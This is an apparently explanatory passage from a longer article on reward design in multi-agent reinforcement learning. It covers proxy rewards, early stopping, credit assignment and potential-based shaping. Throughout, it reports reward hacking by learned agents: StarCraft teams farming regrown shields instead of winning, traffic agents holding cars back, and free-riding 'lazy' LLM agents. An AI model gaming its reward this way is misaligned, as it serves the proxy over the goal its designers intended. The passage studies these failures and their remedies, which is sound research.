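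An agent that farms also risks running out of time. The agent in the earlier 200-step example could farm and still reach the goal because it knew how much time was left. SMAC's agents observe positions, health, shields, terrain and their teammates' last actions, but not the time. The standard MA-Trace agents also had no memory, so they could not count steps. Such an agent cannot decide to farm for a while and then finish. In any given situation it can only finish with a fixed probability, so the length of the battle varies by chance.

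In an invented example, if such a team had 150 steps left, it would run out of time in about 5% of battles with an average farming time of 50 steps, 22% with an average of 100, and 61% with an average of 300. A small change in how readily the agents finish can therefore change the win rate a lot, which may be why it became unstable as well as low.

### Why the harm comes later

Karwowski and colleagues, whose experiments on Goodhart's law appear in the first section, explain geometrically why a proxy can help first and harm later. They consider a single agent in a problem with a finite number of states, and represent its policy as a list of how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. The expected return is then a weighted sum of these frequencies, where each weight is the reward for that state and action.

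The lists that an agent can actually produce form a convex solid with flat faces and sharp corners, usually in a great many dimensions. A reward function corresponds to a direction in this space, and a policy has a high return if it lies far along that direction. The proxy and the true reward are two such directions, with an angle between them. (Karwowski and colleagues measure the angle after removing any differences between the rewards that no policy can affect.)

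Inside the solid, the learning algorithm can move straight in the direction of the proxy. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90 degrees, the true return rises as well. Eventually the policy reaches a face of the solid and has to slide along it to keep increasing the proxy. This new direction may be more than 90 degrees away from the true reward. If so, every gain in the proxy along that face lowers the true return.

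The StarCraft case can be drawn in two dimensions. Take a team that already deals all the damage a battle normally offers, and describe it by its win rate w and by the average number of points d that it earns from regrown shields. Ignoring discounting and small differences in kill bonuses, its return is about 16 + 4w + d. The designers care only about w. Training might then go through these stages:

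| Stage | Change in w | Change in d | Change in return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning to win | +0.10 | 0 | +0.40 |
| Farming with time to spare | 0 | +1 | +1.00 |
| Farming close to the time limit | −0.05 | +1 | +0.80 |
| Farming at the expense of most late wins | −0.25 | +1 | 0 |

The trade-offs in the last two rows are made up. In the first stage the return and the win rate rise together. Once w reaches 1, the team is on a face of the solid, and only d can still increase. At first it increases without any loss of wins, but the time limit then bends the boundary, and the team loses wins as it collects more shields. It continues until another point from shields would lower the win rate by 25 percentage points, which cancels the gain because 0.25 × 4 = 1. MA-Trace's training curves fit this picture, with near-certain wins followed by a rising return and a falling win rate. The picture does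 not by itself explain a median of 0%, which would require trade-offs more favourable to farming than these at every win rate down to zero.

### When to stop training

From this geometry Karwowski and colleagues derive a rule for early stopping, that is, for ending training before the proxy begins to do harm. The designers do not need to know the true reward, only that it lies within some angle θ of the proxy. If the policy is moving at an angle φ to the proxy, the direction of movement can be at most φ + θ away from the true reward. As long as this sum is no more than 90 degrees, the move cannot reduce the true return. Training should therefore stop once

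gain in proxy return per unit of distance < sin θ × the steepest possible gain

where distance means distance in the space of frequencies. If θ is 30 degrees, sin θ is 0.5, and training should stop when the proxy is rising at less than half its steepest possible rate.

In the two-dimensional StarCraft example, the steepest gain in return is √(4² + 1²), or about 4.12 points per unit of distance. The angle between the return and the win rate is about 14 degrees. Multiplying the steepest gain by the sine of that angle, 1/4.12, gives a threshold of exactly 1. Learning to win raises the return by 4 per unit of distance, so training continues. Farming with time to spare raises it by 1, which is just enough for training to continue. Farming close to the time limit raises it by only about 0.8, so the rule stops training just as the win rate starts to fall.

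The rule works this well here because the example uses the exact angle and has only two dimensions. In practice, designers would have to guess θ. If their guess is too small, the guarantee no longer holds, and if it is too large, they may stop a team that was still improving. The rule has to allow for the worst true reward within the angle, so it will also stop some runs in which the true reward would have kept rising. For a battle with continuous positions, the list of frequencies is far too long to write down.

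The geometric argument would apply unchanged to the joint policy if one controller chose every soldier's action. But in SMAC each agent chooses its own action from what it can see, so the team cannot produce every mixture of two joint policies, and the set of achievable frequencies may not be convex. The explanation that the proxy runs into a limit still makes sense for such a team, but the guarantee does not automatically hold.

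Deciding when to stop training is much easier in StarCraft, because the designers know the true objective and can measure it by having the team play test battles. SMAC's evaluation procedure already does this every 10,000 time steps. A researcher who watched the win rate could have kept the version of the MA-Trace team from before the decline. The geometric rule is more useful when the true objective is hard or impossible to measure, provided the designers have some other reason to believe the angle is small.

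### How rarely two rewards are safe together

A good enough proxy might remove the need for early stopping. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) examines how good it would have to be. The paper calls a proxy and a true reward function hackable if moving from one policy to another can raise the proxy return while lowering the true return, and unhackable if no such pair of policies exists.

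Their main theorem concerns the set of all policies, including those that choose actions at random. On this set, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies in the same order, or if one of them gives every policy the same return, which makes it useless for training. If two rewards point in different directions, some small change to the policy will nearly always increase the return under one and decrease it under the other. Ruling this out completely requires the directions to coincide.

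SMAC's rewards fail this test. In the simplified model, a team that wins every battle without any regrowth has a return of 20, while a team that wins 80% of its battles and collects 3 points from regrown shields has a return of 22.2. The designers could have learned this from the theorem before training any agents. The theorem also applies to each agent separately if that agent sees the full state and the others keep their policies fixed, because it then faces an ordinary single-agent problem.

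But the theorem shows only whether the rewards are hackable, and designers usually need to know how much win rate they could lose. Suppose they raised the win bonus from 200 to 2,000 raw points. The rewards would still be hackable, since a team could trade a few wins for a regrown shield. But with only damage counted and no discounting, one regrown shield would make up for a loss of at most 2.5 percentage points of win rate, down from 25. The drawback is that the reward would be sparser. Damage and kills would make up 29% of the designed maximum, down from 80%, so an untrained team would have relatively less to learn from.

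Skalse and colleagues also found an exception for agents that can choose only from a finite set of policies: there are always useful pairs of different reward functions that are unhackable on that set. This makes it risky to judge a reward by the policies a team has produced so far. Early in MA-Trace's training, a higher return went with a higher win rate. A researcher who compared only the policies from that period would have found that the reward ranked them well, because training had not yet produced the policies that broke the pattern.

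### More capable agents

Whether agents reach such policies depends partly on how capable they are. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained agents on deliberately flawed rewards in four settings: traffic control, pandemic policy, blood sugar management and an Atari game. They varied the agents' capability by changing the size of the neural network, the precision of the actions, the noise in the observations and the length of training. More capable agents often earned a higher proxy reward and a lower true reward than less capable ones.

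In the traffic setting, the agent controlled some of the cars where a slip road joins a motorway. The designers wanted short journeys but rewarded high average speed. Smaller networks learned to merge the cars into the traffic, but larger ones learned to hold cars back on the slip road so that motorway traffic could keep moving fast. This raised the average speed, but it also raised the average journey time because the cars on the slip road hardly moved.

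These changes were sometimes sudden. Pan and colleagues describe phase transitions, which are capability thresholds where the agents' behaviour changes qualitatively and the true reward drops sharply. A designer who had tested only the smaller networks and extrapolated from them would have expected further improvement.

The StarCraft team fits the general finding. Its network stayed the same size (two hidden layers of 64 units), so its added capability came from training. Keeping several Zealots alive without being caught takes skill at kiting, and a team that cannot yet do this will die before many shields grow back. Some loops, like the one with plates, are therefore a danger mainly at the start of training, while others, like this one, are a danger mainly after the team has become good.

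It is harder to tell whether the StarCraft team crossed a threshold in Pan's sense. Zawalski and colleagues report that its return rose fast "at some point", but the win rate wavered as it fell, and a learning curve can turn quickly without any underlying threshold. Distinguishing a threshold from a quick turn without one would require comparing several teams with different amounts of skill.

### Correlation and its limits

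The theorem of Skalse and colleagues rules out nearly every proxy, including many that work well in practice. Later work therefore looked for conditions under which an imperfect proxy is safe to optimise. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2025) starts from a reference policy, such as the one already in use. A proxy is acceptable at first if it correlates positively with the true reward over the states and actions this policy produces. Reward hacking occurs if optimising the proxy leads to a policy with a lower true return than the reference policy.

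Under this definition, whether the MA-Trace team hacked its reward depends on the reference team. It did if the reference is the earlier version of itself that won almost every battle. If the reference is instead a weak team that wins one battle in ten, a version that had slipped from near-certain wins to 60% would not count as hacking, because it still did better than the reference. The correlation is undefined for an untrained reference team that never wins, because its true reward is always zero.

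A dense reward can turn against the team's goal even when it correlates very highly with the true reward. Suppose a reference team wins every battle on 3s_vs_5z in exactly 100 steps, with damage spread evenly and no regrowth. Its dense reward is 7.5 raw points on most steps, 17.5 on four steps with a kill, and 217.5 on the last step. If the true reward is 1 at the moment of victory and 0 otherwise, the correlation is about 0.9956, because the large win bonus arrives exactly when the true reward does. Yet the same dense reward led the MA-Trace team to stop winning. The correlation covers only the steps that the reference team takes, and that team never waits for shields to regrow.

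Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan prove a bound that shows how this protection runs out. Let r be the correlation, and measure gains over the reference policy in average reward per step, in units of each reward's standard deviation under that policy. Then

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²)) / r

The term χ², the chi-squared divergence, measures how much the new policy's distribution of states and actions differs from the reference policy's. It is the sum, over all state-action pairs, of the squared difference between the two policies' frequencies divided by the reference policy's frequency. It grows very large when the new policy spends much of its time in situations that the reference policy rarely visits.

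Suppose the reference team spends one step in 10,000 facing a Zealot with a regrown shield, and a farming team spends half its time there. This alone adds about 2,500 to χ². Even with a correlation r of 0.9956, the bound then subtracts about 4.7 standard deviations from the proxy gain, which is nearly 100 raw points per step, while the reference team earns 10. No realistic gain in the proxy could make up for that, so the bound no longer guarantees any improvement. The team won't necessarily do worse, but the correlation no longer helps predict how it will do.

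The bound implies that subtracting a penalty that grows with χ² from the proxy reward during training can serve as a remedy. Developers who train language models from human feedback commonly use a different penalty, which compares the probabilities of actions in each state the new policy visits. In the StarCraft case, a team may behave exactly like the reference team except that it usually holds its fire when a Zealot is nearly dead. The teams' actions differ in only a few situations, but the difference changes the rest of the battle, and the χ² penalty reflects that change because it covers states as well as actions. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan estimated their penalty with a second network trained to distinguish the two policies' behaviour. In four realistic settings, including traffic control and a language model, it prevented reward hacking better than the usual penalty.

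This approach requires a reference policy worth staying close to. Designers may well have one for a language model or a traffic system, but not for a StarCraft team at the start of training, when a strong penalty would keep the team near a policy that loses. The team trained with MA-Trace had a suitable reference only after it had learned to win almost every battle, and by then the designers could have stopped training instead.

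## How dividing the reward among agents can discourage coordination

The failures described so far depend on repetition, as when a chef picks up the same plate again or a team shoots down the same shield again. A dense reward can also work against the team's goal when each agent collects it only once. A reward that an agent can earn alone competes with anything the agent could do with a partner, who may not turn up.

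### A sure payment against an uncertain partner

Suppose two agents each choose between a solo step and a joint act. The solo step always earns 3 points. The joint act earns each agent 10 points if both choose it, but an agent that tries it alone gets nothing. If the partner joins with probability p, joining earns 10p points on average, so it is better than the solo step only when p exceeds 0.3. If the designers raise the solo reward to 6 points, p has to exceed 0.6. With no solo reward, joining would never be the worse choice.

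Game theorists call this an assurance game, or a Stag Hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. *Escaping the State of Nature* (2019) attributes the failure to cooperate in this game to fear that the partner won't. An agent that was sure of its partner's cooperation would always cooperate too. In the better-known prisoner's dilemma, greed also plays a part, because a player gains by betraying a partner who cooperates.

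The game has two Nash equilibria in which the agents do not randomise. Either both agents join or both work alone, and in each case neither agent gains by changing only its own behaviour. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, use a simple model to explain which equilibrium learning agents reach. Each agent has an estimate of p and picks the better action for that estimate. It raises the estimate when the partner joins and lowers it when the partner doesn't. If both agents start above the threshold, both join, their estimates rise, and they keep joining. If both start below it, both work alone, their estimates fall, and they keep working alone.

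Two agents that start with an estimate of 0.5 therefore end up joining if the solo step earns 3 points, and working alone if it earns 6. The joint act earns 10 points in both cases.

Untrained agents usually start much lower. They rarely complete a joint act by chance, just as they rarely deliver a soup, so even a small solo reward can be too large. But a solo step may teach a skill that the joint act requires. The solo reward then helps only if agents that have learned the skill still try the joint act often enough to discover its value.

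Agents are even less likely to coordinate if a failed attempt is penalized. *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization* (2021) proves that policy gradient methods, which gradually make rewarding actions more likely, have very little chance of finding the joint equilibrium when this penalty is large. With payoffs like the paper's, an agent might get 4 points for hunting with its partner, lose 10 for hunting alone, and get 3 for the safe action if its partner hunts or 1 if it doesn't. The agent should then hunt only if it expects its partner to do so at least 92% of the time.

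The learning rule also matters. In a two-stage Stag Hunt, *Equilibrium Selection for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that agents settled on the hare under log-linear learning, in which they nearly always choose the best response to each other but occasionally make mistakes. The same theory predicts that agents will settle on the stag under a rule designed for that purpose. The agents' attitude to risk matters too. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) used payoffs of 4 for hunting together, 2 for the safe action and 0 for hunting alone, so hunting had the higher expected payoff only if the partner hunted with probability above 0.5. Pairs with little aversion to risk reached team returns near 60, while strongly risk-averse pairs stayed near 20. But when the researchers made one partner erratic, the risk-averse agents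 kept most of their return and the others lost much of theirs, so working alone is a sensible policy with an unreliable partner.

### Individual, shared and difference rewards

The threshold of 0.3 assumes that each agent trains only on its own points. Designers can divide the points differently. An individual reward pays each agent for its own actions, and a shared reward pays every agent the team's whole total, G. A difference reward pays agent i for the difference it makes to that total:

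Dᵢ = G(with agent i) − G(without agent i, or with agent i taking a default action)

The other agents' behaviour stays the same in both terms.

For an invented example, take a kitchen with two chefs, A and B, and the price list from the first section, under which a soup earns 17 points for its steps and 20 for its delivery. B uses any onions it finds on the central counter and otherwise fetches its own. If A stands still, B delivers three soups per episode. If A cooks separately, each chef delivers three. If A only passes onions over the counter, B no longer has to walk round to fetch them and delivers eight. The rewards to A are:

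| How the designers divide the points | A stands still (3 soups) | A cooks separately (6 soups) | A passes onions (8 soups) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual: A's own steps and deliveries | 0 | 111 | 0 |
| Mixed: A's own steps, everyone's deliveries | 60 | 171 | 160 |
| Shared: the team's whole total | 111 | 222 | 296 |
| Difference: the total minus what B earns if A stands still | 0 | 111 | 185 |

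Passing onions is best for the team, but A earns nothing for it under the individual reward because B then performs every rewarded step. Under the mixed reward, A gets the full 20 points for each delivery but still earns 11 points less by passing onions than by cooking separately. Halving the weight of the step rewards would fix this case, since A would still earn 160 points by passing onions but only 145.5 by cooking separately.

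*Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems* (Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer, 1999) gives a general test for such conflicts. A system is "factored" if, whenever any one agent alone changes what it does, its own reward and the team's reward both rise, both fall or both stay the same, so an agent can never raise its own reward by lowering the team's.

The individual and mixed rewards fail this test because switching from separate cooking to passing onions raises the team's total by 74 points but lowers A's reward. The shared reward passes trivially. The difference reward passes because the term it subtracts does not depend on what A does, so any change in A's behaviour changes D and G by the same amount, in this case 74 points. Tumer and Wolpert note in *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* that this holds whatever default action the designers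 choose.

Individual rewards can add up to the team's total, as they do in the first row of the table, and still discourage coordination. Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer show this with a problem about a crowded bar. Each of 168 agents picks one of seven nights to attend. A night with x visitors produces x·e^(−x/6) points in total, which is highest with six visitors. The best arrangement puts six agents on each of six nights and the other 132 on the remaining night, which then produces almost no points.

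If the designers split each night's points equally among its visitors, any of the 132 agents on the crowded night can gain by switching to a quiet one. The agent's reward rises from almost nothing to 0.31, while the quiet night's total falls from 2.21 to 2.18. As more agents switch, they spread out to about 24 per night, and every night is overcrowded. In a typical run, the average team reward after 2,000 weeks was 3.25 with the equal split, 6.01 with the shared reward and 13.05 with the difference reward. Agents given the shared reward also reached the best arrangement, but they took 6,500 weeks, more than 30 times as long as agents given the difference reward.

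### What the test leaves out

A reward can pass the test and still leave both agents working alone, because the test considers changes by one agent at a time and the joint act requires two. In the assurance game with a solo payoff of 3, the team's total is 20 if both agents join, 3 if only one joins and 6 if neither does. Under the shared reward, joining is better when the probability p that the partner joins exceeds 0.15, half the threshold for individual rewards. The difference reward, with doing nothing as the default action, has the same threshold as the shared reward. But if the partner is working alone, an agent that tries the joint act lowers the total from 6 to 3, so both agents working alone is still an equilibrium under either reward.

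Peysakhovich and Lerer prove a more general version of this result. They let each agent give weight α to its partner's reward and 1 − α to its own, and show that a higher α widens the range of starting estimates from which the pair ends up cooperating. In our example, the threshold is 0.3 × (1 − α), so equal weights again give 0.15. In their experiments with pairs, including the partner's reward in one agent's objective helped almost as much as doing so for both. Changing only some of the agents was less reliable in larger groups. In a game where five players each chose an effort level and the lowest determined the result, changing several agents sometimes made no difference.

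The test also does not check whether G rewards the right outcome. If G includes points for farmed plates, a chef that farms them raises both its own reward and G, so the system can be factored even if the kitchen produces no soup. Dividing the points better among the agents does not fix this problem. The next section covers shaping rewards that leave a game's equilibria unchanged, which do address it.

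### Free riding under a shared reward

In the kitchen example, A receives 111 points from the shared reward while standing still. This is free riding, in which an agent receives reward for its partners' work. A would receive twice as much by cooking, so the shared reward does not favor idleness. But when B delivers a soup during training, the learning algorithm also credits whatever A was doing at the time, which may reinforce standing still. The passive agents that Carroll and colleagues observed in Overcooked fit this description.

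Larger teams make the problem worse. Suppose each agent adds either 1 point or nothing to the shared reward, with equal probability. An agent's own choice changes the reward by 1 point whatever the team size, but the noise from its partners' choices grows from a standard deviation of 0.5 with one partner to 5 with 100 partners. The agent then needs about 100 times as many episodes to detect its own effect equally well. The difference reward removes this noise in the example because the other agents' points appear in both terms and cancel.

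Teams of language models have the same problem. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025) describes "lazy agents", which contribute little and rely on others, as a persistent difficulty in both these teams and older multi-agent learning. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, lists free riding among fifteen open problems, because a sub-agent that says almost nothing receives the same credit as the others.

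Difference rewards are an obvious remedy, but designers need to know what reward the team would have received in a situation that never happened. In the bar problem, they need only the attendance on the agent's own night. In the kitchen, they would have to run the episode again with A standing still. According to *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026), straightforward estimates of this kind require too much computation when language models generate long texts, so its method uses comparisons that require less, often from samples the team has already produced. *The Trace Is the State* (2026) instead uses the written record that such a team leaves to restart the team from a chosen point with a different action. A team of physical robots could rarely return to an earlier moment so easily.

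The choice of default action can also affect how fast agents learn, even though it doesn't affect the test. Tumer and Wolpert gave up to 1,000 agents one faulty measuring device each and had them decide whether to include it in a combination whose errors should cancel out. Agents with the shared reward had difficulty learning. Agents did best with a difference reward that subtracted the average total over the agent's possible actions. With a fixed default action, they did not make as good use of the extra devices as the team grew. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, a longer treatment of the theory, states that designers generally cannot make a reward both perfectly aligned with the team's goal and perfectly clear as a learning signal.

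Le and Ta (2026) write in *Explicit Credit Assignment through Local Rewards and Dependence Graphs* that individual rewards speed up learning by separating the agents' contributions, but each agent may then neglect the common good. Their method uses a graph of which agents affect which others, and it outperformed both purely individual and purely shared rewards.

### Tasks in which individual rewards do well

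The most direct comparison in Overcooked comes from Tomilin, van den Boogaard and colleagues (2026), in *MEAL*, a benchmark in which two chefs learn one computer-generated kitchen after another and must remember the earlier ones. The researchers trained teams with three kinds of reward in small, easy kitchens and measured deliveries across all the kitchens at the end:

| Reward | Average score | 95% interval |
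|---|---|---|
| Dense, shared | 0.90 | 0.86 to 0.94 |
| Dense, individual | 0.84 | 0.76 to 0.92 |
| Sparse, shared | 0.19 | 0.15 to 0.23 |

The shared reward did slightly better than the individual one, but the intervals overlap and each comes from only five training runs. In some kitchens the individual reward did better. Tomilin and colleagues explain that chefs competing for points used different onion piles and pots, which often made the team more efficient, although the competition sometimes kept them from settling on a stable routine. Switching from sparse to dense rewards made far more difference than how the researchers divided them.

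This comparison is weak evidence about coordination, because one chef can often do all the work in these easy kitchens. The average scores could also be reached without coordination. They were below 1 for both kinds of dense reward, and a score of 1 is the number of soups that one perfect chef could deliver alone. MEAL also includes harder kitchens where chefs have to pass ingredients across counters. A comparison there would be more informative, because the individual reward includes nothing for handing over an ingredient.

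Akella (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Decentralized Learnable Reward Shaping*, reports a much larger gap in a task where three agents have to cover three landmarks without colliding. In one team, each agent had its own small network that learned a shaping reward from local observations. Akella compared it with independent learners (IPPO) and with MAPPO, in which the agents learn with the help of a value estimate based on the whole scene:

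| Team | Landmarks covered, out of 3 | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Individually learned shaping | 0.888 | −24.20 |
| IPPO | 0.960 | −23.19 |
| MAPPO | 0.273 | +1.92 |

Akella concludes that the decentralised agents went for the nearest landmarks and neglected the team's overall positioning, but the scores are weak evidence for this. Because the environment's own reward consists only of penalties for distance and collisions, MAPPO's positive score must include shaping bonuses, and it may not measure the same thing as the other two scores. Akella also gave IPPO and MAPPO the same hand-written bonuses, so the reward design can hardly explain the gap between those two.

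Another flaw is that the formula printed in the paper penalises each agent for the distance to its own nearest landmark. Three agents crowded around one landmark would lose points only for collisions, so a team could score well while leaving two landmarks uncovered. The study does not settle how designers should divide a reward, because it had three training runs per method and no team covered even one landmark on average.

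### When helping earns the helper nothing

In *s3*, Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026) found a case in which the division of the reward determines whether a team works at all. They trained teams of four copies of a small language model that could message each other at any time. In one task, each agent received a private number between 1 and 99, and the team succeeded if any agent submitted all four numbers in order. The shared reward went to every agent when the team succeeded, while the individual reward went only to agents whose own lists were correct.

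Teams with the shared reward succeeded 93% of the time, and teams with the individual reward 13%. A third set of teams, which learned by imitating their own successful attempts, reached 35%. In about 80% of the teams with the shared reward, each agent ended up announcing its number exactly once. With the individual reward, agents increasingly read their messages before sending anything, and many eventually stopped sending their number.

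This problem is harder than the assurance game, in which an agent that is sure of its partner does best to join. An agent's own number helps only its teammates, so the agent gains nothing directly by sending it, even if everyone else cooperates. Sending it also slightly lowers the reward for a correct answer, which falls as the team writes more. Jha and colleagues compare this to a public goods game, in which everyone benefits from contributions but each player would prefer to leave them to the others.

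Their other task was a search through a branching set of rooms, where any agent could find the exit alone. The individual reward did about as well as the shared one, with no significant difference in success. Jha and colleagues explain that reports from teammates help each agent find the exit itself. That explains why agents read messages, but it is less clear why they kept sending them. The episode ended when the first agent got out, so under the individual reward an agent that reported a dead end was helping its rivals.

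Part of the explanation may be that the search agents had learned to share before reinforcement learning, from scripted demonstrations in which explorers announced their routes and reported dead ends. The agents in the number task had no such demonstrations, so the individual reward may have preserved a habit of sharing in the search task that it would not have produced. Jha and colleagues trained the agents only once per condition, so the smaller differences could change if the training were repeated, but a gap of 80 percentage points is unlikely to disappear.

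### When the agent cannot trace the benefit

Agents can fail to help each other even when helping would increase their own reward. Malenfant and Richards, in *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, put two agents in a small grid world with one key and a door for each agent. An agent earns 0.5 points for opening its own door, and each agent earns another 1 point when both doors are open. To open both, whoever uses the key first has to drop it so that the other can pick it up. There is no penalty for dropping the key, and an agent that has opened its door has no further use for it. But each agent sees only the nine squares around it, so it usually cannot tell whether its partner has left the key for it.

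Malenfant and Richards trained agents with nine learning algorithms, and in every case the agents ended up opening both doors less often than agents that acted at random. Agents trained with MAPPO, IPPO and SAF still learned to open their own doors, so they collected the solo reward but missed the joint one. With several of the other algorithms, the agents lost even the solo reward. One of these was COMA, which judges an action by comparing it with what the agent could have done instead, a comparison closely related to the difference reward.

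The researchers then let each agent observe its own most recent action. A plain policy gradient method now opened both doors much more often than random agents, while COMA, MAPPO and QMIX still failed. This suggests that the agents had been unable to connect the joint reward with dropping a key many steps earlier. The successful method's results still varied widely between runs until Malenfant and Richards added a correction for how the joint reward depends on a policy that is still changing.

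The 0.5 points correspond to the solo reward in the assurance game. Malenfant and Richards found that removing either of the two rewards made the successful agents open both doors less often, even though one might expect removing the solo reward to increase cooperation. The solo reward probably taught the agents to use the key, and an agent that has never learned to open its door can't use a key that its partner drops.

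## Shaping rewards that cannot be farmed, and what they leave unsettled

The key-and-door task shows that removing every solo reward does not always work. Designers need a way to reward useful steps early in training without giving agents a reason to pursue those steps instead of the goal. Potential-based shaping gives each state a score and rewards agents only for changes in that score, so an agent that undoes a step loses the reward it gained from that step.

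### Why the payments cancel

The score is called the potential function, Φ. When the environment moves from state s to state s′, the agent receives an extra reward of

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor the agent learns with. Over an episode that passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_N, these rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = γ^N·Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

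Every potential between the first and the last appears twice with opposite signs, so only the two ends of the sum remain. Designers set the potential of the final state to zero. (In an episode that never ends, discounting shrinks that term to nothing.) This leaves

shaped return = original return − Φ(s₀)

The agent has not yet acted in s₀, so its policy does not affect Φ(s₀). Every policy therefore loses the same amount, which leaves the ranking of policies and the gaps between them unchanged. As Klassen notes, this means a policy that is nearly optimal with shaping is nearly optimal without it.

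In the constructed kitchen, a chef could earn 3 points every four steps by returning a plate and taking another. Suppose the designers instead set Φ to 3 while a chef holds a plate and to 0 otherwise, with γ at 0.99:

| Step | What the chef does | Φ before and after | Reward | Discounted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Takes a plate | 0, 3 | 2.97 | 2.9700 |
| 1 | Turns to the shelf | 3, 3 | −0.03 | −0.0297 |
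| 2 | Puts the plate down | 3, 0 | −3 | −2.9403 |
| 3 | Turns to the stack | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

The discounted rewards sum to exactly 0, however often the chef repeats the loop. Under the ordinary plate reward, the same loop was worth about 76 points. Holding the plate longer doesn't help either, because the chef loses 0.03 points per step until it has lost everything it gained.

Points given for useful steps are also subtracted later. A potential based on the usual shaping rewards assigns 3 points for each onion in the pot, 3 for a held plate and 5 more once the soup is on the plate. It reaches 17 just before delivery and drops to 0 afterwards, so the delivery earns 20 − 17 = 3 points. Without discounting, the whole soup is worth 20 points, as under the sparse reward, but the chefs receive most of them earlier.

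### Other shaping rewards can mislead

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that any shaping reward without this form makes a worse policy look best in some environment. Designers would need to know more about the task to rule this out for their own task.

Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2011) give a small example for games with several players in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*. One player can go from a first state to a last state directly or through a third state. Under potential-based shaping, both routes earn the same total shaping reward because they start and end in the same states. Under any other shaping reward, the totals can differ. If the detour earns 3 more points in shaping rewards, and the direct route earns 1.5 points in real reward from the environment, the player has a reason to take the detour.

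The converse is about what could happen in some environment, but designers usually have one particular environment in mind. The ordinary Overcooked rewards are not potential-based, because after chefs deliver a soup, they keep the 17 points they earned for the steps leading up to it. If the kitchen's rules let chefs earn those points only on the way to a delivery, the rewards just raise the value of a soup from 20 points to 37. Chefs can farm the rewards if the designers have overlooked a way to earn them without delivering soup.

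### What carries over to a team

*Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2011) extended the telescoping argument to several agents. If the other agents' policies are fixed, shaping lowers an agent's return by its own Φ(s₀) whatever it does, so its best response does not change. Shaping therefore leaves the game's Nash equilibria unchanged, even if each agent has a different potential or only some agents receive shaping. Lu and colleagues independently reached the same result and also proved the converse.

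Deriving step rewards from a potential also helps with the division of rewards. Under the mixed reward in the last section, chef A earned 11 points less by passing onions to chef B than by cooking separately. If the kitchen is empty at the end, A's potential-based step rewards sum to zero. A then earns 120 points by cooking separately (six soups at 20 points each) and 160 by passing onions (eight soups). A can still receive early rewards for its own steps, but they no longer discourage it from helping.

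In a cooperative game, where all agents share the original reward, the best joint policy remains the best for every agent under potential-based shaping, but there may be many other equilibria. In Forced Coordination, where neither chef can make a soup alone, two chefs who stand still all game are in equilibrium under the sparse reward, because neither can earn anything by changing its behavior alone. The same is true of two chefs who juggle plates all game. With potential-based shaping, juggling earns no net reward, but both equilibria remain because the shaping preserves all of the game's equilibria, including the bad ones.

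### Which equilibrium the agents learn

The assurance game from the last section has a good equilibrium and a poor one. The first number in each cell is the agent's reward and the second is its partner's:

| | Partner joins | Partner works alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent joins** | 10, 10 | 0, 3 |
| **Agent works alone** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

To see how shaping can steer this game, suppose each agent first walks to either a meeting place or a workshop and collects its reward one step later, with no discounting. The designers set an agent's potential to 8 at the meeting place and 0 elsewhere. Walking there earns 8 points, and the next step earns 10 − 8 = 2 points if the partner came and 0 − 8 = −8 if it did not. The totals are still 10 and 0, so the table above is unchanged, and joining is worthwhile only if the partner joins with probability above 0.3.

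But a new learner receives the 8 points before it has learned about the repayment, so both agents are likely to try the meeting place in their first episodes, find each other there and learn that joining is worth 10. If the designers attach the potential to the workshop instead, both agents are likely to go there first and learn that working alone earns 3. An agent that later tries the meeting place will usually find nobody there.

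In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora explains this effect for a single agent. Many algorithms keep a table of Q-values, estimates of how much reward will follow each action in each state. Wiewiora proved that an agent with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as an unshaped agent whose Q-values start at Φ. The potential works like an initial estimate of how good each state is. Devlin and Kudenko showed that the equivalence also holds in a team. A single agent that explores enough will eventually correct a wrong estimate, but in a team the partners adapt to the agent's mistakes in the meantime, so the damage can last longer.

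Their experiment used a game by the computer scientist Craig Boutilier. The first agent chooses between a safe branch worth 9 points and a risky one. On the risky branch, both agents pick one of two actions, and they earn 10 points if the actions match and lose 10 if they do not. The risky branch is therefore worth choosing only if the agents expect to match at least 95% of the time. Devlin and Kudenko trained pairs of agents for 100,000 episodes and repeated each condition 100 times:

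| Shaping | What the agents learned |
|---|---|
| None | To match in 72% of cases |
| Potential that favours matching | To match in 100% of cases |
| Potential that favours mismatching | To take the safe branch |
| Rewards for reaching certain states, not potential-based | To mismatch |

In the third row, a badly chosen potential reduced the rate of matching to zero, although the agents still ended in one of the game's original equilibria. The theorem guarantees that the potential leaves those equilibria unchanged, but not that agents will reach a good one. In the fourth row, the designers gave 10 points for entering the risky branch and 30 for a mismatch. A mismatch then earned 10 + 30 − 10 = 30 points in total and a match only 20, so the extra rewards created an equilibrium that the original game did not have.

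These agents lost just 1 point in 10 with the bad potential, because the safe branch was almost as good as matching. They would lose more from the same kind of mistake in a game with a larger gap between the equilibria. The mistake would also be hard to spot from the learning curve, since agents trained with the bad potential settled after about 10,000 episodes, while those trained without shaping needed 29,000.

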